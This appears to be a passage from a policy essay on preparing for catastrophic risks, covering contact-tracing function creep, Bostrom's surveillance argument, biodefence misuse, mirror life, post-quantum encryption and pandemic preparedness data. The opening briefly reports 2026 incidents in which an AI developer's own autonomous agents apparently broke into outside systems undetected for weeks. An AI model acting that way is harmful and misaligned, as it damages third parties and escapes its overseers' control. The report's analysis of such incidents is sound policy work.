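Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI supports it. A rule requiring a report within three days of discovery would have removed about 26 of the 92 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, which would have required better monitoring. To shorten the last nine days, the government would have needed an agreed contact for AI companies and a duty on whoever received the message to pass it on. Both measures would be cheap and would work equally well for a warning about a new poison.

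### What had no bearing

DNA synthesis screening, sewage sequencing, vaccines and respirators played no part in the 2026 incidents, because the agents needed no biological material and nobody fell ill.

The break-ins did little harm. They did not close hospitals or cut off electricity, so they did not test whether broad emergency laws or a reserve of AI experts would work in a disaster.

### Two readings of the same events

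Some evidence suggests that general institutions helped. AISI, which also studies chemical and biological risks, had documented the rise in hacking ability before the summer. METR and Redwood could investigate the agents' behaviour because they already studied how AI systems go wrong. In Australia, a minister released almost 100 pages of messages after a senator asked for them, and the messages revealed the nine-day delay. A parliament could use the same procedure after an accident in a biology laboratory.

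The incidents could instead suggest that the useful work was specific to cyber-security and to the developers. Hugging Face's security staff ended the intrusion, and better monitoring at OpenAI might have prevented it. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons are old ones, such as isolating untrusted code and limiting what each account can do. Haigh similarly said that the necessary tools and standards already existed and only the urgency was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

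The evidence on stopping attacks favours the second reading. No public account credits AISI or any government with ending the July intrusion. General institutions contributed more to measuring the danger beforehand and investigating afterwards. But this division depends partly on what counts as general. AISI covers many hazards, but cyber-security specialists built its simulated networks, and it could not have run those tests with generalists alone.

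One case can't show which reading is right, because both predict much the same result when the hazard is a cyber-attack. In the earlier invented table, the cyber bet also beats general capacity if a cyber hazard comes first, so the specialists' better performance in 2026 doesn't count against general capacity. The incidents suggest that such capacity has some value against cyber-attack, but they provide no evidence of its value against the other five hazards.

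Cyber-security also favours specialists more than most fields do. Companies have employed people to defend their networks for decades, while no comparable profession exists for mirror bacteria. The attacker was unusual too, because OpenAI could stop its own agents, search their records and apologise to the victims. A hostile group would hide the evidence and might try again.

A serious biological incident would be a better second test. Without waiting for one, the Australian government could run an exercise like those suggested earlier for standing experts. An AI company could start it by sending a made-up warning about a new toxin to the inbox that received the Medicare email.

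## How preparation can create new dangers

Many preparations can do harm because people may misuse them or react badly to them, but an exercise built around a made-up toxin is harmless as long as its warning contains no working recipe.

A measure with harmful side effects can still be no-regret if its benefits outweigh those harms and its other downsides. A vaccine that gives a few people a serious reaction can pass this test. Misuse is harder to weigh than most downsides because nobody knows in advance how much of it there will be. It can also happen even if none of the hazards arrives, and it may be hard to stop once it has begun.

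### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Function creep happens when a system built for one purpose comes to be used for others. Singapore launched a contact-tracing app called TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones with the app recorded which other phones had been nearby, so health officials could find people who had met someone with COVID-19. Ministers said that the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

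On 4 January 2021, a minister told Singapore's Parliament that ordinary criminal procedure law already let the police obtain TraceTogether data (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, 2021). The police had done so in a murder case. According to an opposition speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), another minister admitted that he had forgotten about that law when he gave his assurances about the data.

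A month later, Singapore's Parliament limited police use of contact-tracing data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). Requests would also have to come from an officer of at least inspector rank and be approved by the criminal investigation department. The *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, states that the police had made no further requests by April 2022.

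The direct harm was therefore small, and many people would approve of using the data to solve a murder. The greater harm may be that people are slower to believe a similar promise in a worse outbreak. The South China Morning Post reported fears of lost trust, but it is hard to tell whether people did lose trust. From May 2021 people needed the app or a matching token to enter many public places, so the number of users doesn't show how many trusted it.

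Legal limits work best if legislators pass them before anyone collects the data. Australia came close in May 2020, when its parliament made it a crime to use data from its new app for most purposes other than contact tracing. The app had launched less than three weeks earlier. But a law may not be enough. In 2021, police in the German city of Mainz who were looking for witnesses to a death obtained details of 21 people from a check-in app, although German law forbade it. They could not have got a similar list from Germany's official warning app, which kept its record of encounters on each person's phone. That design is a better safeguard than a law, but it also stopped health officials from seeing whom to call.

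### Human genetic material in sewage

Metagenomic sequencing reads everything in a sample, so it also picks up human DNA. Sewage from a large treatment plant contains DNA from so many people that it would be hard to pick out one of them, but a sample from a single building or aircraft contains DNA from far fewer. In 2023, University of Florida wildlife researchers reported recovering human DNA from river water, footprints on a beach and the air in a room. Some of it was good enough to show mutations linked to disease.

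Even viruses in sewage can be traced to a small group of people. In 2022, scientists in Wisconsin tracked an unusual version of the COVID-19 virus from a treatment plant back through the sewers to the toilets of one business with about 30 employees. They wanted to understand a long-lasting infection, but an employer could use the same approach to look for illness or drug use among its staff.

There seems to be no public case of police identifying someone from a city's sewage, so this risk is largely hypothetical. Laboratories can reduce it cheaply by deleting human genetic sequences before they store or share the data. They would also have to destroy the original samples or restrict access to them, because someone could sequence them again.

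### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that much broader surveillance might be the only general protection against dangerous inventions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

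Bostrom imagines, for example, that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in two ways. Governments would need the ability to stop almost any individual from committing a serious crime, and countries would need the ability to reliably resolve their most dangerous disputes. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

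He argues for surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery. Supply controls fail if the ingredients are widely available, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

Reducing the number of would-be attackers also helps less than one might expect. Suppose it might take anywhere from one attacker to a million to devastate civilisation, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then lowers the chance of devastation by only about 5 percentage points (log₁₀2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.05). Bostrom estimates that it would reduce the risk by 5 or 10%.

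The remaining option is to watch everyone. He describes a world in which people wear tags with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and human officers check what it finds. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output, though at 2019 market exchange rates it would have been slightly more than 1%. A government might have only hours or days of warning, so it would have to build the system beforehand, but it could leave most of it switched off.

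Bostrom himself calls such a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism". Any later government could switch it on and find its opponents before they organised, which might make that government almost impossible to remove. This defence against one disaster could therefore help bring about AI-enabled autocracy, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists among the dangers that societies should prepare for.

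False alarms would be a problem even under a well-meaning government. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, a country of 60 million has 60 of them. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 would flag about 6,000 innocent people, or 100 for every attacker. Bostrom thinks the public would accept locking up innocent people at that ratio after several cities had been destroyed. But the system is supposed to be ready before the first attack, when far fewer people would accept it.

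*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, doubts that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their number matters only if an attack needs many people rather than one. A more serious limit is that domestic surveillance would not restrain the government running it from building a pathogen or a swarm of armed drones. Bostrom therefore argues that general protection would also require much stronger global governance, though he does not judge whether surveillance or stronger governance would be desirable overall.

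He answers the worry about totalitarianism by suggesting that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. TraceTogether gives this some support, since ministers might have remembered the criminal procedure law if they had been less rushed. But a system built early also gives officials more years to misuse it.

Bostrom suggests reducing the danger through "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use the system, and each user sees only the information needed for the task. For example, a health agency, a court and an auditor could each hold part of the key to an encrypted database. SecureDNA, a free DNA screening service, already works somewhat like this. It uses cryptography to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences without seeing the orders or revealing the list.

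Split keys protect a database well against a rogue official, but a government that controls all the keyholders can still open it. They are therefore a reasonable safeguard for sewage data, which would give an autocrat little help, but would be a poor one for recordings of everything that everyone does.

### The anthrax letters

Researchers who develop defences against dangerous germs need samples of the germs and the skill to grow them. Anyone with both can also carry out an attack.

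In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, acting alone, had sent them. Ivins worked at the army's main biodefence laboratory and had spent his career on anthrax vaccines. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators alleged that "intense personal and professional pressure" had driven him to the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*.

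Part of the case was genetic. Investigators found four distinctive mutations in the mailed anthrax and looked for them in 947 samples from laboratories. CIDRAP's *NRC* reports that eight samples had all four mutations and apparently all came from a single flask, which Ivins maintained.

The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) describes a review requested by the FBI, which found that the genetic similarities fitted the FBI's account. But the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently, so the science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The reviewers made no finding about Ivins's guilt, and no court tested the rest of the evidence. Investigators had also spent years on Steven Hatfill, another former scientist at the laboratory, before they cleared him. The letters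 are therefore a probable but unproven example of a defence programme producing an attacker.

The United States responded by expanding biodefence. In 2007, GAO counted 15 laboratories for the most dangerous germs, including at least one still being planned, up from 5 before the attacks. The Scientist reported that another 1,362 laboratories at the next level down had registered with the CDC by 2008. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) notes that the growth had begun in the 1990s, so the letters only sped it up.

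This research may prevent far more harm than it causes, but nobody has calculated the total risk. In 2009 GAO found that no agency was assessing the combined danger from these laboratories. Its recommendation to put one body in charge of that assessment had still not been carried out in December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

Tracking quantities, as nuclear facilities do with plutonium, would not solve the problem, because a thief could take too few bacteria to be missed and grow more. The best safeguard is probably to limit how many people have access, vet them repeatedly and require two people to be present for the most dangerous work. This slows research, and it would not catch two people stealing together.

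### The virus hunt that stopped before it started

Some defensive research looks for dangerous germs that people have not yet encountered. In October 2021 USAID, the American foreign aid agency, launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to find unknown animal viruses that might infect people. The programme planned to collect nearly half a million samples and isolate at least 12,000 new viruses, according to *US halts virus hunting research program amid concerns over outbreak risks* in Becker's Hospital Review.

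Knowing which viruses exist in the wild could help scientists prepare tests and vaccines. But while collecting or studying samples, a field or laboratory worker could catch a virus that would otherwise never have reached a city. And if scientists published a ranking of which viruses infect human cells best, an attacker could use it to choose one.

According to the BMJ Group, two senior White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID to close the programme two months after its launch. USAID ended it in July 2023, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reported that the programme had received about 10% of its money and had not begun fieldwork. The closure shows how officials weighed the risk, but not how large the risk was.

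Evidence of the benefits is also limited. An earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, found 1,173 viruses between 2009 and 2020, of which 958 were new. GAO's *Virus Field Research* (2024) concludes that such work has helped scientists respond to outbreaks and has some power to predict them, but that its effect on prevention is hard to establish. Researchers warned in 2016 that SARS-like viruses from bats could cause another outbreak, but the warning did not prevent COVID-19.

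GAO suggests requiring a risk assessment with every proposal for federal funding. Researchers could also inactivate viruses where they collect them, so that laboratories could read the genes without handling anything infectious. This would rule out experiments on live viruses, which might reveal more but are the most dangerous part of the work.

### Warnings that attackers can read

Threat assessments can create what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Attackers might learn from an assessment which methods are likely to work, or be inspired just by reading that an attack is possible.

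Warnings about a weapon can draw attackers' attention to it. In one well-known case, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda is not known to have produced a working biological weapon, so the case doesn't show that warnings make attackers more capable. Other evidence is scarce because few attackers explain where their ideas came from and governments keep some of their assessments secret.

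Secrecy can also do harm. It left the chemical weapons treaty's scientific advisers unable to assess Novichok agents, and it can protect officials from criticism. It can also be hard to arrange, because a scientist who wants colleagues to keep quiet about a discovery may have to tell them what it is.

Letting each research team decide alone whether to publish dangerous findings is risky. Suppose 50 teams know something dangerous, and each independently has a 2% chance of deciding that it should be published. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even though nearly all of them think it unwise. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

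A better safeguard is to have people outside the project review the decision and then to publish in tiers. The researchers who got AI-redesigned proteins past DNA screening did this in 2025. They published their main findings but left the sensitive data with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that decides who may see it. Most planners don't need such data. A hospital can prepare for a thousand patients with burned lungs without knowing how to make the gas.

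### Defences that alarm a rival

A defence can look like preparation for an attack. During part of the Cold War, the US tracked Soviet submarines so well that a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, whom Bostrom quotes, believed it could have seriously damaged the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. Those submarines were meant to let the Soviet Union retaliate after a nuclear attack. If Soviet leaders had known they might lose the submarines, they would have had more reason to fire first in a crisis.

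Biodefence can cause similar suspicion. In the late 1990s a CIA project built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how to defend against it. The United States did not mention the project in its yearly declarations under the treaty banning biological weapons, and *The New York Times* revealed it in September 2001. American officials considered the work defensive and therefore legal, but a foreign government could not have confirmed from outside that it was defensive. There is no good evidence that the project led any country to arm itself.

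Governments can reduce suspicion by declaring such projects and inviting foreign scientists to visit. They can also choose defences with an obvious peaceful use, such as air filters in schools. Vaccinating an army against one rare germ, by contrast, might suggest a plan to use that germ as a weapon.

### Whether protection encourages risk-taking

People who feel protected may take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved, but later studies of seat-belt laws mostly found that the laws did save lives. Masks don't seem to make people careless. In a large trial in Bangladesh, 29% of people kept their distance from others in villages where researchers promoted masks, compared with 24% in villages where they didn't.

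There is much less evidence about organisations. An AI company might release a model with stronger biology skills because it expects DNA suppliers to catch any misuse, and a laboratory might attempt a riskier experiment because it has a vaccine. Regulators could guard against this by setting limits on models and experiments and not loosening those limits automatically when defences improve.

### The payoff table with misuse included

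Suppose that misuse lowers the payoff of general capacity by 20 in every future in the earlier invented table. The table below also includes a version of general capacity with a safeguard that itself lowers the payoff by 2 but reduces the loss from misuse to 5. The payoffs for the pathogen bet, the cyber bet and doing nothing are unchanged.

| Option | Pathogen first | Cyber hazard first | Unlisted hazard first | Largest regret |
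|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity, no misuse | 30 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| General capacity, misuse costs 20 | 10 | 5 | −5 | 70 |
| General capacity with safeguard | 23 | 18 | 8 | 57 |
| Pathogen bet | 80 | −10 | −10 | 60 |

When misuse is set at 20, general capacity is worse than no preparation against an unlisted hazard, so it is no longer a no-regret preparation. Under minimax regret, the pathogen bet is now the best choice. Adding the safeguard reverses both results.

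General capacity remains no-regret, meaning it would do some good in every future, as long as the loss from misuse is below 15, but minimax regret stops selecting it once that loss exceeds 10.

This comparison is unfair if specialised programmes can also be misused, as the anthrax letters suggest. If misuse also reduced the pathogen bet's payoff by 20, its largest regret would rise to 80, while that of general capacity would fall to 50 without the safeguard and 37 with it. General capacity would then be the minimax-regret choice in either case, even though it would not be a no-regret option without the safeguard.

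Real misuse is also less predictable than a fixed loss of 20. A 10% chance of losing 200 has the same average loss, but if the misuse happened, general capacity would be worth −170 even in the pathogen future. A safeguard that made misuse rarer would raise the average value without changing that worst result. To improve the worst result, a government has to limit the damage misuse can do. For example, if it deleted contact-tracing data after a month, an official who broke the rules could learn only whom people had met in the past month.

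## When preparing for one technology does better than general capacity

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, but a government with even a rough estimate of them can ask how likely a hazard must be before preparing for it specifically is worth more than building general capacity.

### The break-even probability

In the original version of the invented table, the pathogen bet yields 80 if a pathogen comes first and loses 10 if anything else does. General capacity yields 30 against a pathogen, 25 against a cyber hazard and 15 against an unlisted one. If p is the chance that a pathogen comes first, and the other two hazards share the remaining chance equally, the average yields are:

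- Pathogen bet: 80p − 10(1 − p) = 90p − 10
- General capacity: 30p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 10p

The two are equal when 80p = 30, so the pathogen bet is better if p is above 0.375. By the same method, the cyber bet has a higher threshold, about 0.57, because it improves less on general capacity when its hazard arrives (50 compared with 25).

More generally, a bet is better than general capacity when

p > B ÷ (A + B),

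where A is how much more it yields than general capacity if its hazard comes, and B is how much less it yields, on average, if another hazard comes. In the pathogen case, A is 50 and B is 30. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the invented numbers | Pathogen bet is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| The bet yields 200 against a pathogen instead of 80 | 0.15 |
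| General capacity yields 60 against a pathogen instead of 30 | 0.60 |
| A government with general capacity can add a pathogen programme after the outbreak starts and still reach 65 | 0.67 |

Preparing for one technology therefore makes most sense when the hazard is likely, the tailored measure has a large advantage, the lead time is long, and no general measure would do much the same job. The case doesn't need to be strong on every count. For example, if A is a thousand times B, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough.

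The weak point is p. A government that knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.6 can't use this calculation to choose between the two kinds of preparation.

### Why a mixture usually does better

In these formulas, every pound achieves as much as the one before, so the best result comes from spending the whole budget on whichever measure has the higher average. In practice, the first laboratory in a region usually adds more than the tenth, so splitting the budget may achieve more.

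Suppose the benefit of each measure grows with the square root of the money spent on it, and the bet on one technology yields twice the benefit of general capacity for the same spending. With a budget of 100, spending everything on the bet yields 2 × √100 = 20. Spending 80 on the bet and 20 on general capacity yields 2 × √80 + √20, or about 22.4, which is the best possible split.

Under minimax regret, a mixture is better than either option alone, even without diminishing returns. If the payoffs in the original table scale with spending, a government that puts about 30% of its budget into the pathogen bet and the rest into general capacity has a largest regret of about 35, compared with 50 for general capacity alone and 60 for the bet alone.

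The exception is a measure that has no effect below a certain size. A half-built vaccine factory makes no vaccine, so a government that can't afford to finish one should spend the money on something else.

### Mirror bacteria and the case for not making them

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses mostly one form of each. Proteins have left-handed building blocks, and DNA has right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down.

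The same resistance could make a living mirror cell dangerous. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to other immune cells, but the enzymes that do the cutting work poorly on mirror proteins. Viruses that kill bacteria could not reproduce inside a mirror cell, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest one. Mirror bacteria would also have trouble feeding, because they couldn't use many natural sugars and amino acids. However, some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can grow on those alone.

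Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) described these dangers in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. They estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Several of the 38 scientists involved had once seen making mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds while studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

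They proposed that nobody create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", as quoted by Think Global Health. Research on individual mirror molecules could continue.

General measures are a poor substitute for barring the creation of mirror life. Air filters and respirators would protect some people, as would the few antibiotics that have no handedness, and chemists could make mirror-image versions of others. But filters and respirators can't protect crops in a field, and nobody could treat every wild animal. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) concludes that prevention is the only reliable defence. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, there would be few reliable early warnings, and once one mirror organism existed it might be too late to prevent the harm.

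The ban also gives up little, since nobody is close to making a mirror cell and the most useful products don't require one. In the formula, B is tiny and A is enormous, so the ban is worth having even if mirror bacteria are very unlikely to be as dangerous as the scientists fear.

The main scientific objection is that nobody has observed a mirror organism. British government advisers pointed out that its reversed structure might help it avoid the immune system but also make it worse at infecting natural cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news. This is a good reason to doubt predictions that mirror bacteria would destroy all life, but a weaker reason to build one as a test, because researchers can study how immune cells respond to mirror proteins without making anything that reproduces.

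Deciding where the ban should begin is harder. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could make mirror drugs more cheaply, but would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя*, a Ukrainian news report, describes limits on mirror ribosomes as something the United States and China could still agree on. A ban that starts at the finished cell leaves chemists free to do useful work, but also lets them complete most of the dangerous steps.

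By late 2026, scientists' own restraint still seemed to be the main barrier to creating mirror organisms. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board had issued a warning, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem. kz24.news reports that *The Economist* had urged countries to refuse funding for mirror organisms, regulate orders for unusual components and restrict AI systems that could help make the organisms. RAND wants the United States to approach China first, since a ban that only allies joined might start the competition it was meant to prevent.

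### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Banks, hospitals and governments protect much of their data with public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve them quickly. No existing quantum computer is large enough to break this encryption. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a common type of key would take 20 million quantum bits, but in 2025 one of them lowered the estimate to less than a million.

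Post-quantum cryptography replaces methods that are vulnerable to quantum computers with ones that neither quantum nor ordinary computers are known to be able to break. It runs on ordinary computers. NIST, the American standards agency, began a public competition for new methods in 2016 and published the first three resulting standards in August 2024.

An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer is available. The Canadian researcher Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test. If s is the number of years that data must stay secret, m the years needed to replace the encryption, and q the years until someone has a suitable quantum computer, an organisation is already late when

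s + m > q.

Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, replacing the current encryption takes ten years, and a computer that can break it arrives in 15. Records sent just before the replacement is complete will be readable for the last five of the ten years they must stay secret.

Governments have set deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant encryption well before they expect to need it. In 2025 Britain's NCSC told large organisations to find their vulnerable systems by 2028, replace the most important ones by 2031 and finish by 2035. The United States had also set a target of 2035, and in 2024 the White House estimated that the switch would cost federal civilian agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years.

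Security staff, backups and an emergency law might stop an intruder from copying more files, but they can't make the copies already taken unreadable. Longer keys of the old kind would help only slightly, because the work of breaking them grows much more slowly with key length for a quantum computer than for an ordinary one. Two organisations could deliver secret keys by courier, but this would be impractical for a shop with a million customers.

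The objection to adopting quantum-resistant encryption now is that a large quantum computer may not arrive for decades and the new methods have had less testing. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. Many systems therefore use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. Designers can also write software that makes it easy to swap one method for another. This adds a small general capacity to preparation for one technology, and it would be useful if AI-assisted mathematicians found a flaw in one of the new standards.

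### A smallpox vaccine used against mpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, until a vaccination campaign eradicated it. Officially, only two laboratories keep the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, but governments worry that someone else has kept samples or could rebuild it from its published genome.

After the 2001 attacks, the United States ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine for $428 million, less than $3 a dose. The chance of a smallpox attack was unknown and probably low. But most people have no immunity, doctors already know that vaccination works, and a factory can't make doses for a whole country in a few days. A vaccine platform might produce a new smallpox vaccine quickly, but nobody could test how well it prevented a disease that no longer exists.

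The older type of smallpox vaccine contains a live virus that can cause heart inflammation and is dangerous for people with weak immune systems, so the American government also paid to develop a safer one, now sold as Jynneos. It protects against mpox too, because the smallpox and mpox viruses are closely related, and American regulators approved it for both diseases in 2019.

Mpox spread around the world in 2022, and the United States alone had about 30,000 cases that year. Preparations for smallpox helped, because they had produced a vaccine, Jynneos, that also protects against mpox. Americans received more than a million doses, and studies found that two doses were roughly 66% to 89% effective at preventing the disease.

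The United States had once stockpiled about 20 million doses of Jynneos but let them expire, and only about 2,400 usable doses remained in the country when the outbreak began. More doses were in Denmark, some still in bulk storage. Officials had plenty of the older vaccine, but it was a poor choice for an outbreak in which many patients had HIV. In August regulators allowed clinics to inject a fifth of the normal dose into the skin, which let the supply cover more people.

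The vaccine worked against a virus its buyers hadn't mainly planned for, but that virus was a close relative of the one they had. It would have been useless against COVID-19. Its success against a second virus is a reason to ask which related hazards a specific countermeasure would also cover before buying it.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Hallett (2024) concludes in *Module 1*, the COVID-19 inquiry's first report, that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" by planning for influenza. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

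Giving priority to influenza was reasonable. Influenza caused all five of the respiratory pandemics between 1918 and 2009 on Hallett's list of past outbreaks. A coronavirus may have caused the 1889 pandemic, but nobody is sure. SARS and MERS, the two dangerous coronaviruses known before 2019, had killed fewer than 2,000 people between them. Hallett accepts that the priority was understandable and still calls influenza the biggest predictable danger from any pathogen.

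Britain's mistake was to neglect almost everything except influenza. The 2011 strategy claimed officials could adapt it to a disease like SARS, but it also treated stopping the spread of a new influenza virus as impossible. So Britain had built no system it could expand to test people, trace contacts and isolate those infected. It had spent more than £400 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu, which doesn't work against coronaviruses. In March 2020 it stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospital because it didn't have enough tests.

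A high chance of influenza didn't justify preparing mainly for influenza, because those preparations had diminishing returns. After buying millions of courses of Tamiflu, the government would probably have gained more from a small tracing team than from another million courses. It had reason to create one after officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016, because the exercise produced proposals for a quarantine plan and a way of collecting data on patients' contacts. Hallett found that the government repeatedly failed to act on such exercises, and recommends that it plan for a wider range of scenarios instead of a single worst case.

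### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a man who had returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed him. The virus infected 186 people and killed 38, and the government angered the public by refusing at first to name the affected hospitals.

The government then changed the law so that investigators could obtain phone location and card payment records during an outbreak. It hired more investigators, opened a permanent emergency centre and created a fast route for authorising new tests. In December 2019 the disease control agency rehearsed its response to an unknown pneumonia in a family returning from China.

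South Korea found its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later, officials asked more than 20 companies to develop tests, and on 4 February they authorised the first one. By the end of the year, the country had reported about 900 deaths, or 17 per million people, compared with more than 1,000 per million in Britain.

The reforms can't explain all of that difference. South Koreans were used to wearing masks, and other East Asian countries without a large MERS outbreak also had few deaths. The virus that causes COVID-19 is also closely related to the MERS virus, so the pandemic was an easier test of the reforms than an unfamiliar kind of pathogen would have been. But the fast authorisation route and the investigators, unlike Tamiflu, would be useful against almost any infection. South Korea prepared for a repeat of MERS by fixing the parts of its response that had failed, and most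 of those parts weren't specific to MERS.

In early 2020 authorities used the tracing powers to publish patients' movements in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them, and officials later released less detail.

### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

The Global Health Security Index allows a broader test than Britain and South Korea alone. The American organisation NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security first published it in October 2019. It scores 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes its 140 questions, which also cover health care, international commitments and wider political and social risks. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and both then had very high death tolls from COVID-19.

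Early studies found little sign that high preparedness scores had helped. Using deaths up to July 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.31 between a country's score and its death rate, so better-prepared countries tended to report slightly higher death rates. The result depended heavily on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation among major European Union countries and Britain went from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021.

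In a larger study in *The Lancet*, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. To try to remove differences that governments couldn't control, they adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and income, and adjusted the share of infected people who died for age and general health. They then compared the results with measures of preparedness, health care, government and trust.

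The preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with either outcome. Trust was more closely related to infection rates. If the relationships were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 12.9% of infections, and raising people's trust in each other to that level would have prevented 40.3%. But trust tends to be high where inequality and corruption are low, so the study can't show that trust itself made the difference. The factors used in the adjustment left about 61% of the variation in infection rates unexplained.

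Later work found that preparedness did matter. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared index scores with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, in 183 countries. Using excess deaths avoids relying on each country's ability to diagnose the disease. To adjust for age, the study divided each country's excess deaths by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. The correlation with the index was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths than their age structure would suggest.

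A correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the differences between countries, and it disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They say this is because those estimates rely more on reported deaths. They may be right, but for countries with poor death records, their preferred estimates also come from a model, and its assumptions could have produced part of the result.

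Differences in reporting are certainly large. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that rich countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9%. A country with a 10% higher score reported its deaths about 11% more completely, which would make it look worse in a simple comparison. With adjustments for reporting, age and income, the same difference in score went with a death rate about 16% lower after 100 days and 10% lower after 300, although the later result was only borderline. (One researcher on both studies worked for NTI, which helps produce the index.)

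Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided modelled deaths by using only 59 countries with complete monthly records. Higher scores again went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Smaller groups make any relationship harder to detect, but the index may also have partly measured which countries were rich and well run.

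The details of the 2023 study fit that explanation. Deaths had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness and −0.52 with infrastructure quality, but only −0.12 with exercising response plans and −0.03 with emergency response operations. A government can write a response plan in a year, but it can't become effective that quickly. The weak result for exercises doesn't prove they are useless, because the index recorded whether a country held them, not whether it fixed the problems they revealed. Britain, for example, held exercises but left many of those problems unfixed.

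These studies cover one disease and don't compare general capacity with a tailored measure. A government can't use them to estimate the 25 or the 15 in the general capacity row of the invented table. They do suggest that the 30 against a pathogen is too high if the government's capacity exists mainly in documents. A lower figure would reduce the probability at which the pathogen bet becomes the better choice.
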